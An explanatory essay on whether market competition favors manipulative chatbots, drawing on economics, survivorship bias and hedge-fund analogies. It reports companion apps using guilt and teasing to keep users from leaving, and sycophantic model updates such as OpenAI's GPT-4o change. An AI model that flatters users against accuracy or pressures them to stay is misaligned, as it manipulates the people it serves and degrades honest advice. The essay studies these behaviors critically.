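# Does competition among AI products favor manipulative and engagement-maximizing ones?

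## What it means for a market to select AI products

Market selection is the process by which products or firms grow, survive and are copied if they do better on what the market rewards, while others shrink or exit. Economists use the idea to explain why an industry ends up with one kind of firm rather than another. It also applies to AI chatbots, which compete for users. ChatGPT alone has more than 1 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Its competitors include general assistants such as Anthropic's Claude, and companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai, which offer an ongoing personal relationship with a character. Some of these products flatter their users, hold their attention or press them to buy, and it is an open question whether competition favors the ones that do.

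Two hypothetical companion chatbots differ only in how they reply when a user says goodbye. The plain chatbot wishes the user a peaceful day. The coaxing chatbot says it has one more thing to say before they go. Which will have more users in three years?

Both replies come from an experiment in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025). In it, 1,161 American adults talked to a chatbot for fifteen minutes and then sent a farewell, to which the chatbot gave one of six replies at random. People could then leave or go on for up to ten more minutes. Those who got the plain reply sent 0.23 further messages on average. Those who got the "one more thing" reply sent 3.60, and stayed about 98 seconds instead of 16. The effect on messages is big, but it doesn't show whether people keep using the app. In a later experiment by the same researchers, such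 tactics also made people more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it, so a chatbot that prolongs conversations this way could still lose users.

### Where persuasion becomes boundary-pushing

Boundary-pushing behavior is product behavior that wins users or revenue by approaching or crossing accepted ethical limits. Flattery is a mild example. It can become sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or praise the user even when this makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse. Emotional pressure to stay is another example. One farewell reply in the experiment began, "I exist solely for you, remember?" A shopping assistant that invents a deadline to hurry a sale is using deceptive persuasion. General assistants show weaker forms of the same behavior. In March 2026, OpenAI updated one of ChatGPT's models to reduce "teaser-style phrasing" such as "You'll never believe…",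 according to its *Model Release Notes*.

Many things that keep people using a product are not manipulative. Engagement, meaning measured use such as time spent, messages sent or return visits, also rises when a product is good. A language tutor that sends a learner the nightly practice reminders they asked for is persuading them, but few learners would object. A workable test is whether users would want the product to keep doing what it does if they knew what it was doing and why.

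De Freitas and colleagues tried something close to that test. They measured enjoyment, reasoning that "manipulation" would be the wrong word if people stayed because they enjoyed the conversation. Curiosity and anger explained the extra messages, but enjoyment did not. In about three quarters of the continued conversations they coded, the person again said they meant to leave. The "one more thing" reply is harder to classify, because everyone in the coded sample who kept talking after it showed curiosity, only about 4% reacted badly, and novelists end chapters the same way.

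AI companies also disagree about whether return visits show that a product is useful. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) rejects time spent as a measure of success but treats daily, weekly or monthly returns as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think*, which explains why Claude carries no advertising, lists return visits alongside time spent as metrics that advertising gives a company reason to increase, and adds that the most useful conversation may be a short one. Neither source is neutral, since OpenAI has since begun to sell advertising and Anthropic's essay also promotes its product. Both readings fit some users, but a usage log can't distinguish a visit from someone whose code finally runs from a visit from someone who cannot sleep without the app. Evidence about particular acts, such as a false claim or a guilt appeal after a goodbye,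 is therefore more reliable than evidence about total minutes.

### Variation, inheritance and growth

For selection to occur, the members of a population must differ, they must pass on their differences, and some differences must lead to faster growth than others. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) takes these three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin.

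AI products differ in how much they pressure and flatter users. De Freitas and colleagues sent 200 goodbyes to each of six companion apps, with a language model writing the user's side of the conversation, and counted the replies that used guilt, teasing or similar pressure. The rate was 59% at PolyBuzz, 57% at Talkie, 31% at Replika, 26.5% at Character.ai, 13.5% at Chai and zero at Flourish, a wellness app. For general assistants, Rozado's *The Age of AI Flattery* simulated 2,400 conversations in which the user pushed back against the chatbot's first answer, and found flattery in around 10% of replies from some models and more than half from others. Another language model judged the replies, so the differences between models are more reliable than the exact rates.

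AI products inherit traits more loosely than animals do. Companies train new models partly on responses from existing models, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes, and copy any feature they can see in rival products. A company can also remove a trait with one update, as OpenAI set out to do with the teasers. A bad trait can therefore spread quickly through an AI market, but it can also disappear quickly if companies choose to remove it.

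Companies can grow in users, revenue and investment. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that firms survive if they make profits and disappear if they suffer losses. So far, AI companies have been able to survive despite losses. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, reports that Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, including $72.4 billion in non-cash charges, while its revenue rose to $16.29 billion from $1.16 billion a year earlier. A company in that position grows as long as investors expect profits later, so the market also selects for whatever investors take as a sign of future profit.

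A market can favor manipulative products without anyone intending it. Alchian imagines travelers who leave Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has gasoline stations. Soon the only travelers still moving are on that road, and an onlooker might think they chose wisely. If the gasoline is then moved to a different road, other travelers start moving again, though none of them has changed course. Similarly, a company whose chatbot coaxes users to keep talking only because some training signal happened to favor teasing endings gains as much from the coaxing as a company that planned it. The agents in the simulated market that Pilgrim and colleagues built did not know how they earned their money.

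Alchian's paper makes two further points that limit what selection can do. First, success is relative to actual competitors, so the fastest runner wins even if nobody runs hard. The dictionary entry *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) opens with a related line of Alchian's, that the mark of success is realized profits, not maximum profits. Second, how common a type of conduct becomes depends on the probability that somebody tries it and the probability that it survives once tried. If no serious company will launch a coaxing chatbot, competition has none to favor, however well it would have sold. Economists have not always read the paper this way. *One analogy can hide another* (2009) recounts that evolutionary economists hail it as a revival of their approach, while mainstream economists cherish it as a defense of the assumption that firms maximize profits. Alchian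 claimed only that whatever survives did better than the alternatives someone had tried, though the mainstream reading can suggest that it must be the best available.

### What the customer pays for

What counts as doing better depends on how a product earns money, and AI products earn it in several ways.

With a flat monthly subscription, an extra message uses computing power but brings the company no extra revenue. The company makes money when subscribers renew, and both usefulness over months and attachment lead them to renew. A companion app can offer either.

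Advertising gives a company a reason to keep users in its app longer, since more time there means more places to show an ad. Anthropic's essay gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without advertisers has only the causes to consider, while one with advertisers also has a possible sale to consider. ChatGPT began showing ads in February 2026 and now has more than 100,000 advertisers in 83 countries, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. OpenAI put annualized ad revenue (the recent rate projected over twelve months) at $1 billion in August. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that it rose from $2 billion before the holiday period to $3 billion by early December, though the $3 billion figure follows a Cyber Monday spike and may not hold. *OpenAI annualized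 revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) puts the company's total annualized revenue at $50 billion in October, so ads bring in about a twentieth of its income.

Business contracts reward finished work. The buyer is often not the user, and a company that pays for thousands of seats can test rival products side by side. In *The case for regulating AI companions*, Goedecke argues that GPT-4o, OpenAI's mass-market model of 2025, flattered people more than o3, the model professionals preferred, because flattery would have made o3 worse at its job and so worse for business. The argument is plausible, but Goedecke gives no data for it, and one of Rozado's results fits it poorly. A newer Claude model flattered users more often than an older one, even though Anthropic earns its money from business contracts and subscriptions and has more than 11,900 customers who each brought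 in at least $100,000 over a year.

OpenAI's finance chief told shareholders in August 2026 that business customers now brought in more revenue than consumers, according to a CNBC report relayed in IT之家's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026). At the start of the year, about 60% of revenue came from consumers and 40% from businesses. OpenAI also reportedly wants its staff to focus on short-term revenue instead of a larger user base before it goes public, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026). A product trait that attracts free users but brings in no income is worth less to such a company than it was a year earlier.

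Companion apps mix subscriptions, in-app purchases and ads, and how an app makes money is a poor guide to how it behaves. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried ads when De Freitas and colleagues tested them. PolyBuzz and Talkie had the highest rates of manipulative replies to users' goodbyes, but Chai had the lowest of the five commercial apps, well below Replika, which the researchers do not list among the apps with ads. Five apps are too few to establish whether the source of income affects manipulation.

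### Four processes that are easy to confuse

Suppose that in three years most popular chatbots coax their users to stay. This could happen in several ways, and each would require different evidence to establish.

A market can select between firms. Companies with coaxing products grow and companies with plain ones shrink, without any company changing what it does. Alchian gives an example in which wages rise and every businessman surveyed says he has not adjusted his labor force. Yet firms that use less labor relative to capital now have lower costs than the rest and are more likely to survive, so the average firm changes although no single firm did. Researchers who only interviewed AI executives would miss the same kind of shift, but they would see it in market share figures.

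Selection also happens inside a firm, and faster than in the market. In training, a model writes responses, reward signals score them, and high-scoring responses become more likely. For an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, OpenAI added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing the results. The users liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the test results were good. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and fueled their anger, and within days the company began to withdraw it. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the problem and that user ratings had probably amplified it. In this account, competitors played no part and no customer had to switch products.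 The remedy was also internal. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to the checks that a model must pass before launch.

A feature can spread when a company decides to copy a rival. When xAI gave its chatbot Grok a "companions" mode, Goedecke guessed that OpenAI would enter that market if the product made money, and that Anthropic and Google probably would stay out. Alchian expected a great deal of copying, because managers who cannot work out the best course copy the features that visibly successful firms have in common, whether or not those features caused the success. Coaxing could therefore spread through an industry even if it earned nothing, as long as the leading product happened to do it.

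Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole population by the members that survive, as people do when they judge investment funds by the ones that stayed open. It distorts what an observer sees without changing the market itself. A reviewer who examines the ten most popular companion apps in three years will not see the ones that coaxed users just as hard and then closed or lost their place in the app stores. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, and each pair plays until both players have won the same number of tosses. At one toss a second, eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. Someone who saw only those pairs might look for a special reason they had lasted so long. Alchian's rule is to draw no conclusion from long survival without knowing how many started.

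### How a small advantage compounds

Selection between products follows simple arithmetic. Call a product's growth factor the number of users at the end of a month divided by the number at the start. Let R be the coaxing chatbot's share of the market divided by the plain chatbot's share. Each month, R changes like this:

new R = old R × (coaxing chatbot's growth factor ÷ plain chatbot's growth factor)

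Only the ratio of the growth factors matters, so the plain chatbot can add users every month and still lose share. Suppose the ratio is 1.02, a 2% advantage that is too small to notice in any one month. The ratio would be roughly this if the plain chatbot lost 10% of its users each month, the coaxing one lost 8%, and neither gained new users. If they start with equal shares, R starts at 1. The coaxing chatbot's share is 56% after one year and 62% after two. After 36 months, R is 1.02 multiplied by itself 36 times, or about 2.04, and the coaxing chatbot's share is 2.04 ÷ 3.04, or about 67%, twice the plain chatbot's share.

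This example assumes that coaxing gives a chatbot an advantage, but the farewell experiment cannot show whether it does. If coaxing annoys enough people that the ratio is 0.98 instead, the coaxing chatbot has about 33% after the same 36 months.

A scandal can erase the coaxing chatbot's lead even when its monthly advantage is real. If half of its users give up on chatbots altogether at the end of the third year, R falls from 2.04 to 1.02 and the two products are about level again. If those users switch to the plain chatbot instead, the coaxing one's market share drops to about a third. Losing half its users once cancels 35 months of a 2% monthly advantage, so a product that has such a scandal about every three years gains nothing in the long run.

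A ban is worse, because growth cannot resume from zero. Suppose there is a 1% chance each month that regulators or app stores shut the coaxing chatbot down for good. Its chance of lasting 36 months is 0.99^36, or about 70%. If it survives, it has 67% of the market, so its expected share is 70% of 67%, or about 47%, which is less than it started with. But in the 70% of cases where no ban has come by then, investors and rivals who study the record see a product that grew steadily to two thirds of the market.

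## How risky funds come to dominate the record of successful funds

Like a coaxing chatbot that risks a ban, some investment funds accept a small chance of collapse in exchange for earning a little extra in most years. Economists have studied such funds for decades, with far more data than anyone has on chatbots, and have found that risky funds can look skilled simply because the failed ones drop out of the record. Investors who choose funds by that record may then put their money in the riskiest ones.

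### Volatile funds that look skilled

By the early 1990s, researchers had evidence that mutual funds that had done well tended to keep doing well. Investors could profit from this pattern if the good returns came from skill. *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* (Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues, 1992) showed that the same pattern can also appear when no fund has any skill, if some funds have more volatile returns than others and the funds that do poorly drop out of the data.

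Suppose that each year 100 steady funds either beat the market by 2 percentage points or trail it by 2, with equal chances. Another 100 volatile funds beat it or trail it by 20, also with equal chances. Every fund matches the market on average. Any fund that trails by more than 10 points in a year closes, and the firm that sells the data deletes its history. After two years, all the steady funds are still open, along with about 25 volatile ones that beat the market both times. An analyst who buys the data sees the same 25 or so funds far ahead of the rest in both years. Those funds appear highly skilled, but about half of them will close the next year.

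Hendricks, Patel and Zeckhauser (1997), in *The J-Shape of Performance Persistence Given Survivorship Bias*, reran the simulation from the 1992 paper, which uses figures estimated from actual stock portfolios. They created 600 funds with no skill, ran them for four years and dropped the worst 10% each year, which left 393. When they split the survivors into a better and a worse half by one year's results, the better half tended to do better the next year too. When they split them into eight groups, the worst group in one year did better the next year than the groups just above it, which makes the graph look like a J. A fund that did terribly but escaped closure is probably volatile, and the volatile funds that survive have high average returns.

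Real funds did not show this J-shaped pattern. In earlier work by the same researchers, the worst-performing eighth of funds was also the worst in the next quarter, and later results improved at almost every step from the worst group to the best. Hendricks and colleagues concluded that the performance of real mutual funds persists in the short run. Survivorship can create a false appearance of skill, but it doesn't explain this evidence.

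### How much the missing funds matter

Leaving out failed funds also raises the average return. In *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues measured the effect with a nearly complete record of diversified American stock funds from 1962 to 1995. Of 2,071 funds, 1,346 were still operating at the end. Most of the other 725 had merged into another fund or shut down, and they had trailed the survivors by about 4% a year.

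An analyst who used only the surviving funds would have overstated the average return by 0.07% a year in a one-year sample, 0.37% in five-year samples, 0.66% in ten-year samples and about 1% in samples longer than 15 years.

The bias grows with the length of the sample because whether a fund closes depends on its returns over several years. Suppose a fund closes when its combined return over two years falls too low. A surviving fund's return in the final year of the sample was tested once, combined with the year before. Its return in an earlier year was usually tested twice, once with the year before and once with the year after. A longer sample contains a larger share of these twice-tested years. If a single bad year decided whether a fund closed, the bias would be the same at every length.

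A 1% error is large in the mutual fund business. In *Compensation Structures in the Mutual Fund Industry* (strategy+business), Keith Brown and Laura Starks put the typical management fee in the 1990s at 0.25% to 0.60% of assets. An extra 1% a year compounds to 22% over 20 years.

The riskier funds in the Carhart data were also more likely to disappear. Each year, 4.5% of aggressive growth funds disappeared, compared with 2.9% of long-term growth funds and 3.3% of funds that sought both growth and income. A list of survivors therefore leaves out more failures among aggressive funds than among cautious ones. *Survival* (Brown, Goetzmann and Ross, 1995) showed that this kind of filter produces a false link between risk and return among the securities that remain.

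Carhart and colleagues also tested whether survivorship made good performance seem to last, and found that it did the reverse. Performance persisted strongly in the full data and less strongly among survivors alone. Funds that lost money year after year tended to close, while funds that lost once and then recovered stayed in the data, so the survivors looked less consistent than the whole population. The 1992 paper had also allowed for this possibility. Even in the full data, most of the persistence came from known patterns in stock returns, such as the tendency of recent winners to keep rising for a while, so it was weak evidence that managers had skill.

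### A fund that fakes skill

Volatile funds have visible swings in their returns, but a fund with hidden tail risk can have steady returns. It has a small chance of a very large loss, which does not show in its record until it happens. Foster and Young (2007) explain how to build such a fund in *The Hedge Fund Game*.

Their fictional manager, Oz, opens a hedge fund (a largely unregulated investment pool) with $100 million. Oz promises to beat one-year government bonds by at least 10 percentage points a year for five years. Investors may leave at the end of any year. They pay a common hedge fund fee of 2% of assets each year plus 20% of any gain above the bond rate.

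At the start of the year Oz sells binary call options, each of which pays its buyer $1 million if a certain event happens by the end of the year and nothing if it doesn't. Oz picks an event that the market gives a 10% chance, such as an unusually large rise in the S&P 500 index of American shares, so each option sells for $100,000.

Oz puts all the investors' money and the proceeds from the options into Treasury bills (short-term government debt) that yield 4%. The fund must be able to pay every buyer, so the number of options, c, has to satisfy c = 100 + 0.1c, in millions of dollars. That gives about 111 options and $111.1 million in Treasury bills.

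There is a 90% chance that the event does not happen, in which case the options expire worthless and the fund ends the year with about $115.5 million, a gross return of 15.5%. Oz takes 2% as the management fee and 2.3% as a share of the gain, which leaves investors with 11.2%. There is a 10% chance that the event does happen, in which case Oz pays out $111 million and only about $4.5 million of interest is left. Averaged over both outcomes, the fund ends the year with about $104.4 million before fees, hardly more than the $104 million Treasury bills alone would have produced.

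Oz repeats this every year. The chance of five years without a crash is 0.9^5, or 59%, and if the fund then closes on schedule, nobody finds out about the risk. Allowing for the chance of a crash, Oz's expected fees over the five years exceed $19 million. Until a crash, the fund earns the same 15.5% every year, so an investor who measured risk by the swings in its returns would find none.

Foster and Young doubt that real managers use anything this transparent, but think that subtler versions probably exist. One example, from the economist Andrew Lo, is selling other investors protection against a sharp fall in share prices. The seller collects a steady income as long as no such fall occurs. They also cite a finding that many hedge funds that invest in shares have returns resembling those from selling such protection, though this does not prove that the managers intended it. Investors lose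 the same amount whether the manager sincerely believes in the strategy or is a con artist.

The paper's main theorem covers any record, not just Oz's. Let x be the factor by which a fund beats its benchmark in a given year, so that 1.03 means 3% ahead. A manager with no skill can produce any chosen series of factors of 1 or more, over T years, with this probability:

1 ÷ (x₁ × x₂ × … × x_T)

The formula follows from the bet being fair. An unskilled manager cannot raise the fund's expected value, but can arrange a bet that multiplies the fund's value by x with probability 1/x and wipes it out otherwise. For Oz, x is 1.155 ÷ 1.04, or about 1.11 a year. Over five years that compounds to about 1.69, so the chance of winning all five bets is 1 ÷ 1.69, or 59%.

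Modest records are easy to fake. These are Foster and Young's figures for the chance that a faker gets through without a crash:

| Yearly return above the benchmark | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 5% | 78% | 61% | 38% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

More frequent reports do not help, because a manager can make a smaller bet each day and end up with the same odds over the year. Even the record in the table that is hardest to fake is weak evidence of skill if enough managers try. Of 1,000 managers who aim to beat the benchmark by 20% a year for 20 years, about 26 will succeed by luck.

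Foster and Young then looked for a pay contract that would keep Oz out but still attract skilled managers. Delaying the pay is not enough. Suppose a manager with a $100 million fund receives nothing for ten years and then 20% of the total gain above the benchmark, which doubles over that time. A manager who fakes a 3% annual edge has a 74% chance of collecting $13.8 million and a 26% chance of collecting nothing, and the scheme costs almost nothing to set up. Requiring managers to put their own money into the fund does little better. They can offset that stake with trades elsewhere, and even if a rule stopped them, the stake would not reduce a faker's expected wealth relative to a skilled manager's.

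If managers must put down a deposit that they lose when the fund fails, a deposit big enough to deter fakers who care only about their average gain also deters every skilled manager. Let F be the fee for a good record, D the deposit, and P the product of the yearly factors. A skilled manager could have invested the deposit privately and gained D × (P − 1), and so will accept the contract only if F is greater than that. A faker collects F with probability 1/P and loses D with probability 1 − 1/P, and so gains on average if F/P is greater than D × (1 − 1/P). Multiplying both sides by P gives F greater than D × (P − 1), the same condition as for the skilled manager.

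The published version, *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010), concludes that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers by their returns alone. Managers can still game a scheme that postpones bonuses or makes them return past pay after a loss (a clawback), unless investors can also see what the fund holds and how it trades.

### Two thousand funds after five years

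Suppose 2,000 funds open with $100 million each. Half copy Oz, each betting on a different event so that they do not all crash together. The other half honestly hold Treasury bills, earn 4% and charge a 2% fee. A fund that crashes closes, and no investor adds money to any fund.

After five years about 590 gamblers remain, and each has grown by 11.2% a year to $170 million. All 1,000 honest funds remain, with $110 million each. If the 1,590 open funds are ranked by return, gamblers take the top 590 places. The surviving funds returned an average of 5.4% a year, while the average for all the funds, including those that crashed, was a little over 1%.

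Survival alone, however, does not favor the gamblers. After 410 of them have failed, the group holds slightly under half the assets, about $100 billion compared with the honest funds' $110 billion. Each year a tenth of the gamblers lose nearly everything and the rest grow by 11.2%, so the group's total assets stay almost the same (0.9 × 1.112 ≈ 1), while the honest funds grow by 2%. Before fees, both groups would have grown by about 4% a year. The gamblers fall behind because their managers also take a fifth of the gains above the bond rate.

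After 20 years only about 122 gamblers are left, and their share of the money has fallen to 41%. But each now has $836 million, compared with $149 million for an honest fund, so the surviving gamblers are the largest funds in the market.

New money can reverse the result. Suppose investors, impressed by the rankings, add 10% to the assets of each surviving gambler at the end of every year and add nothing to the honest funds. After five years the gamblers hold about $162 billion, or 59% of the total. An inflow of about 2% a year would keep the two groups level. The new money faces the same 10% annual chance of near-total loss as the money already there.

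If all the gamblers bet on the same event, as they might if they all used the S&P 500, they would survive or crash together. There would be a 59% chance that all 1,000 had a perfect record after five years and a 41% chance that none was left. If they all survived, even an analyst who kept a full list of closed funds would find no failures on it.

### Where the new money goes

Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024), in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, found that American mutual funds whose performance ranked in roughly the top fifth of their investment style attracted much more new money than the rest. In the example above, the top fifth would consist entirely of gamblers.

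Losing funds do not shrink as much as winning funds grow. Brown and Starks reported that, while the whole industry was growing, past winners gained assets and past losers roughly kept theirs. Managers earn a percentage of assets, and many also receive a bonus based on rank. One typical scheme pays a full year's base salary for finishing in the top quarter, half a year's salary for the second quarter and nothing for finishing below the median. A manager who is below the median in the autumn therefore has little to lose from a risky bet, since falling further does not reduce the bonus. Very large losses could still get the manager fired.

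Economists call this a tournament, and they have tested whether managers behave as if they were in one. Brown, Harlow and Starks studied 334 growth-oriented funds from 1980 to 1991, comparing the volatility of each fund's returns before and after the middle of each year. Funds that were behind at midyear tended to increase their risk relative to funds that were ahead, and the effect was strongest in the last few years of the study. In *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives*, Chevalier and Ellison (1995) estimated how inflows depended on returns between 1982 and 1992, and used this to work out when a manager would gain from taking more risk and when from taking less. They then compared the shares that funds held in September and December, and found that managers did shift their risk in line with these incentives.

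Chen and colleagues dispute the usual account, in which losing managers raise their risk. The losers' risk could rise relative to the winners' just as well because the winners became more cautious. In their model, several managers compete for a single prize over two periods, and there is no penalty for taking risk. All of them start at maximum risk, because whoever gets ahead can then protect the lead. In the second period, the leader cuts risk if the lead is big enough, and everyone else stays at the maximum. A narrow lead is not worth protecting against many rivals, because one of them will probably get lucky and overtake the leader.

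They tested this on daily returns of American funds from 1999 to 2022. Funds leading at the end of June then reduced their annualized volatility by 0.42 percentage points relative to funds in the middle, and those with bigger leads reduced it more. Yet the funds at the bottom also reduced theirs, by 0.34 points. The model does not predict this, and Chen and colleagues suggest that managers with poor results may fear losing their jobs. *Changes in Mutual Fund Flows and Managerial Incentives* offers another reason the older finding may have faded. Before 2000, low performers took more risk toward the end of the year, but afterward they did not, and this risk-taking declined as the rewards for top performance became less lopsided.

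The evidence that lopsided inflows reward risk is therefore stronger than the evidence that struggling managers always respond by gambling. The leaders' caution also does not contradict the first stage of the model, in which everyone takes maximum risk to get ahead. But these studies mostly measure ordinary swings in returns. A fund like Oz's would have looked like one of the least volatile in the sample, so the studies cannot show how common hidden tail risk is.

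### When stricter selection favors luck

Witte (2012), in *Fund managers*, found in a simulation that intense competitive pressure led to risk-seeking and weakened the dominance of the most skilled managers. The virtual managers differed in how much they put into a risky asset and in how much excessive risk they accepted, meaning risk that made their portfolios inefficient. These traits evolved as the simulation removed some managers and bred replacements from others. Witte varied the competitive pressure by changing the share of managers removed at a time and the time between removals. Selection did not necessarily favor managers with efficient portfolios.

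The steady and volatile funds from earlier show how the exclusion rate can have this effect. After one year, about 50 volatile funds are 20 points ahead of the market and 50 are 20 points behind, with the 100 steady funds in between. If the worst quarter of the 200 funds must close, all 50 closures are volatile funds, and steady funds become the majority. If the worst three quarters must close, only the 50 lucky volatile funds survive, because steady funds have no chance of reaching the top quarter.

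The interval matters because good and bad luck partly cancel out over time, while the effects of skill add up. If a manager's skill adds 2 points a year and luck typically adds or subtracts 20, the typical effect of luck after one year is ten times that of skill. After 25 years, it is only about twice as large, at 100 points to 50, provided each year's luck is independent of the others. Frequent removals based on the latest year's result would give that skill little time to show.

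Luck that lasts causes a different problem. *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) simulated an industry of 50 firms. Each firm's performance was the sum of its skill, which was 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a random amount of luck. In every period, new firms replaced the worst-performing 10%, and on average half of the new firms were skilled. Skill was unrelated to risk-taking, and each firm's skill stayed fixed.

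In one version, each firm drew its luck once, when it entered, and kept it for life. If the luck came from a normal distribution (a bell curve), the share of skilled firms kept rising. If it came from a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are much more common, the share rose at first and then fell back toward its initial 50%. Firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20.

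The decline happens because only firms with extreme performance last that long, and under heavy tails extreme performance is almost no evidence of skill. If luck is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a new firm with a performance of 2 has about an 82% chance of being skilled. With the simulation's heavy-tailed distribution, the chance is 71%. If the firm's performance is 20 instead, it is almost certainly skilled under the normal distribution, because 20 points of luck are far less likely than 19. Under the heavy-tailed distribution, 20 points are nearly as likely as 19, so the chance that the firm is skilled falls to about 53%.

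When Denrell and colleagues instead redrew each firm's luck every period, the share of skilled firms rose steadily under both distributions, because skilled firms were more likely to survive each new draw. The share could fall again if luck accumulated from period to period and a large enough fraction of firms exited each period. One very large stroke of early luck could then keep a firm ahead for a long time, and a newcomer could learn less about good practice by copying the oldest firms than by copying somewhat younger ones.

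## When selection removes risk-takers, and what carries over to AI products

Other economists have argued that competition weeds out bad decisions, including bad risks. Milton Friedman made the best-known version of this argument in a 1953 essay. He argued that a business prospers and gains the resources to expand if its decisions come close to maximizing its returns, whether it makes them by habit, guesswork or careful calculation. Otherwise, it loses resources and survives only as long as outsiders supply more. On this account, competition can't yet discipline an AI company whose investors cover its losses.

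*Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) describes how economists extended the argument to investors. Paul Cootner wrote in 1964 that traders who forecast share prices better than average would grow richer. Their forecasts would then have more influence on prices, which would move closer to true values.

Mutual funds tend to close after poor results, which fits Friedman's argument, but some of the funds that close have only been unlucky. Linnainmaa (2010), in *Reverse Survivorship Bias*, followed 2,599 American stock funds that opened in 1984 or later, about a third of which disappeared within ten years. The average fund trailed a simple risk-adjusted benchmark by 0.71% a year, while Linnainmaa estimated the managers' true ability at 0.05% above it. Funds' records can understate their managers' ability because some funds close after bad luck, before good luck can make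 up for it.

### Why a higher average return can lead to ruin

Suppose a bet on a coin toss wins 60% of the time and pays even money. A bettor who stakes 20% of their wealth on every toss multiplies it by 1.2 after a win and by 0.8 after a loss. Five tosses typically bring three wins and two losses, which would turn $100 into about $111, a gain of about 2% a toss. A bettor who stakes 60% multiplies their wealth by 1.6 or 0.4, so the same five tosses would turn $100 into about $66, a loss of about 8% a toss.

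| Share of wealth staked | Average gain per toss | Typical growth per toss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% |
| 60% | 12% | −8.1% |

After 100 tosses with 60 wins, the bettor who stakes 20% has about $750 and the one who stakes 60% has two cents. But averaged over every possible run of 100 tosses, the second bettor has over $8 million and the first has about $5,000. A few extraordinarily lucky runs produce nearly all of that $8 million. The second bettor needs at least 67 wins to come out ahead and has about a 9% chance of getting them.

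In 1956, John Kelly worked out what share of wealth to stake on a bet to make wealth grow fastest in the long run. The investment firm Elm Wealth explains that for an even-money bet this share is 2p − 1, where p is the chance of winning, so the best stake on this coin is 20%. Staking everything is justified only when a win is certain, as with the two-headed coin in *The Kelly Criterion*, an online explanation of the rule.

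By the same measure, the fund that Foster and Young's fictional manager runs is a very bad bet. Its average return is about the same as that of Treasury bills, but if it restarted after each crash with whatever was left, it would typically shrink by about 17% a year before fees.

Companies face a similar choice between average gain and survival. Blume and Easley describe a model by Dutta and Radner in which a firm that maximizes its expected dividends keeps only limited reserves, so a run of losses eventually bankrupts it. Firms that pay out less have a chance of lasting indefinitely, so a market of old firms may contain hardly any that maximized profits.

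### When accurate traders win

People often take too much risk because they misjudge the odds. A bettor who follows Kelly's formula and thinks the coin wins 80% of the time would stake 60% of their money. So whether markets remove such people is partly a question about beliefs.

In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley (2006) describe a simple market in which traders bet against each other on two outcomes, A and B. All the traders save the same fraction of their wealth each period and divide it between the outcomes according to their beliefs. Suppose A has a 60% chance. An accurate trader puts 60% of savings on A and 40% on B, while an overconfident trader puts 80% on A and 20% on B. The ratio of the accurate trader's wealth to the other's falls by a quarter each time A happens (0.6 ÷ 0.8) and doubles each time B happens (0.4 ÷ 0.2). If they start with equal wealth, the accurate trader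 is about 2.8 times as rich after six As and four Bs. The market price is an average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth, so it moves from 70% toward the correct 60%.

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved a much more general result. Traders with accurate beliefs end up with all the wealth if these conditions hold:

- Markets are complete, which means that traders can bet on or against every possible event.
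- All traders are equally patient.
- The economy's total resources stay within fixed limits.

Under these conditions, traders' taste for risk does not affect who survives. At least one trader must also start with accurate beliefs, since the market cannot select for beliefs that nobody holds.

The result can fail if any one of the conditions isn't met. In the simple market, suppose the accurate trader saves 85% of their wealth each period and the overconfident trader saves 95%. The overconfident trader's extra saving outweighs their bad bets, and they end up with all the wealth.

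Incomplete markets can also favor the mistaken trader. In an example from Blume and Easley, two traders can buy only one asset, which doubles their money each period, but one of them believes it triples their money. The optimist saves more as a result, and the accurate trader has no way to bet against the optimist's belief. The accurate trader's share of their combined wealth falls from half to about 2.5% in nine periods. Blume and Easley admit that they contrived the numbers, but the example shows that accurate beliefs may not protect traders who can't bet on them.

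*The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) gives the best-known counterexample. Its overconfident traders underestimate how much returns vary, so they take more risk than equally cautious investors who judge that variation correctly, yet they can come to own most of the wealth. In the coin example, a very cautious bettor might stake only 5% and grow their wealth by 0.9% a toss. If overconfidence led an equally cautious bettor to stake 20%, that bettor's wealth would grow by 2% a toss. Here overconfidence partly offsets excessive caution, though enough overconfidence would still ruin the bettor.

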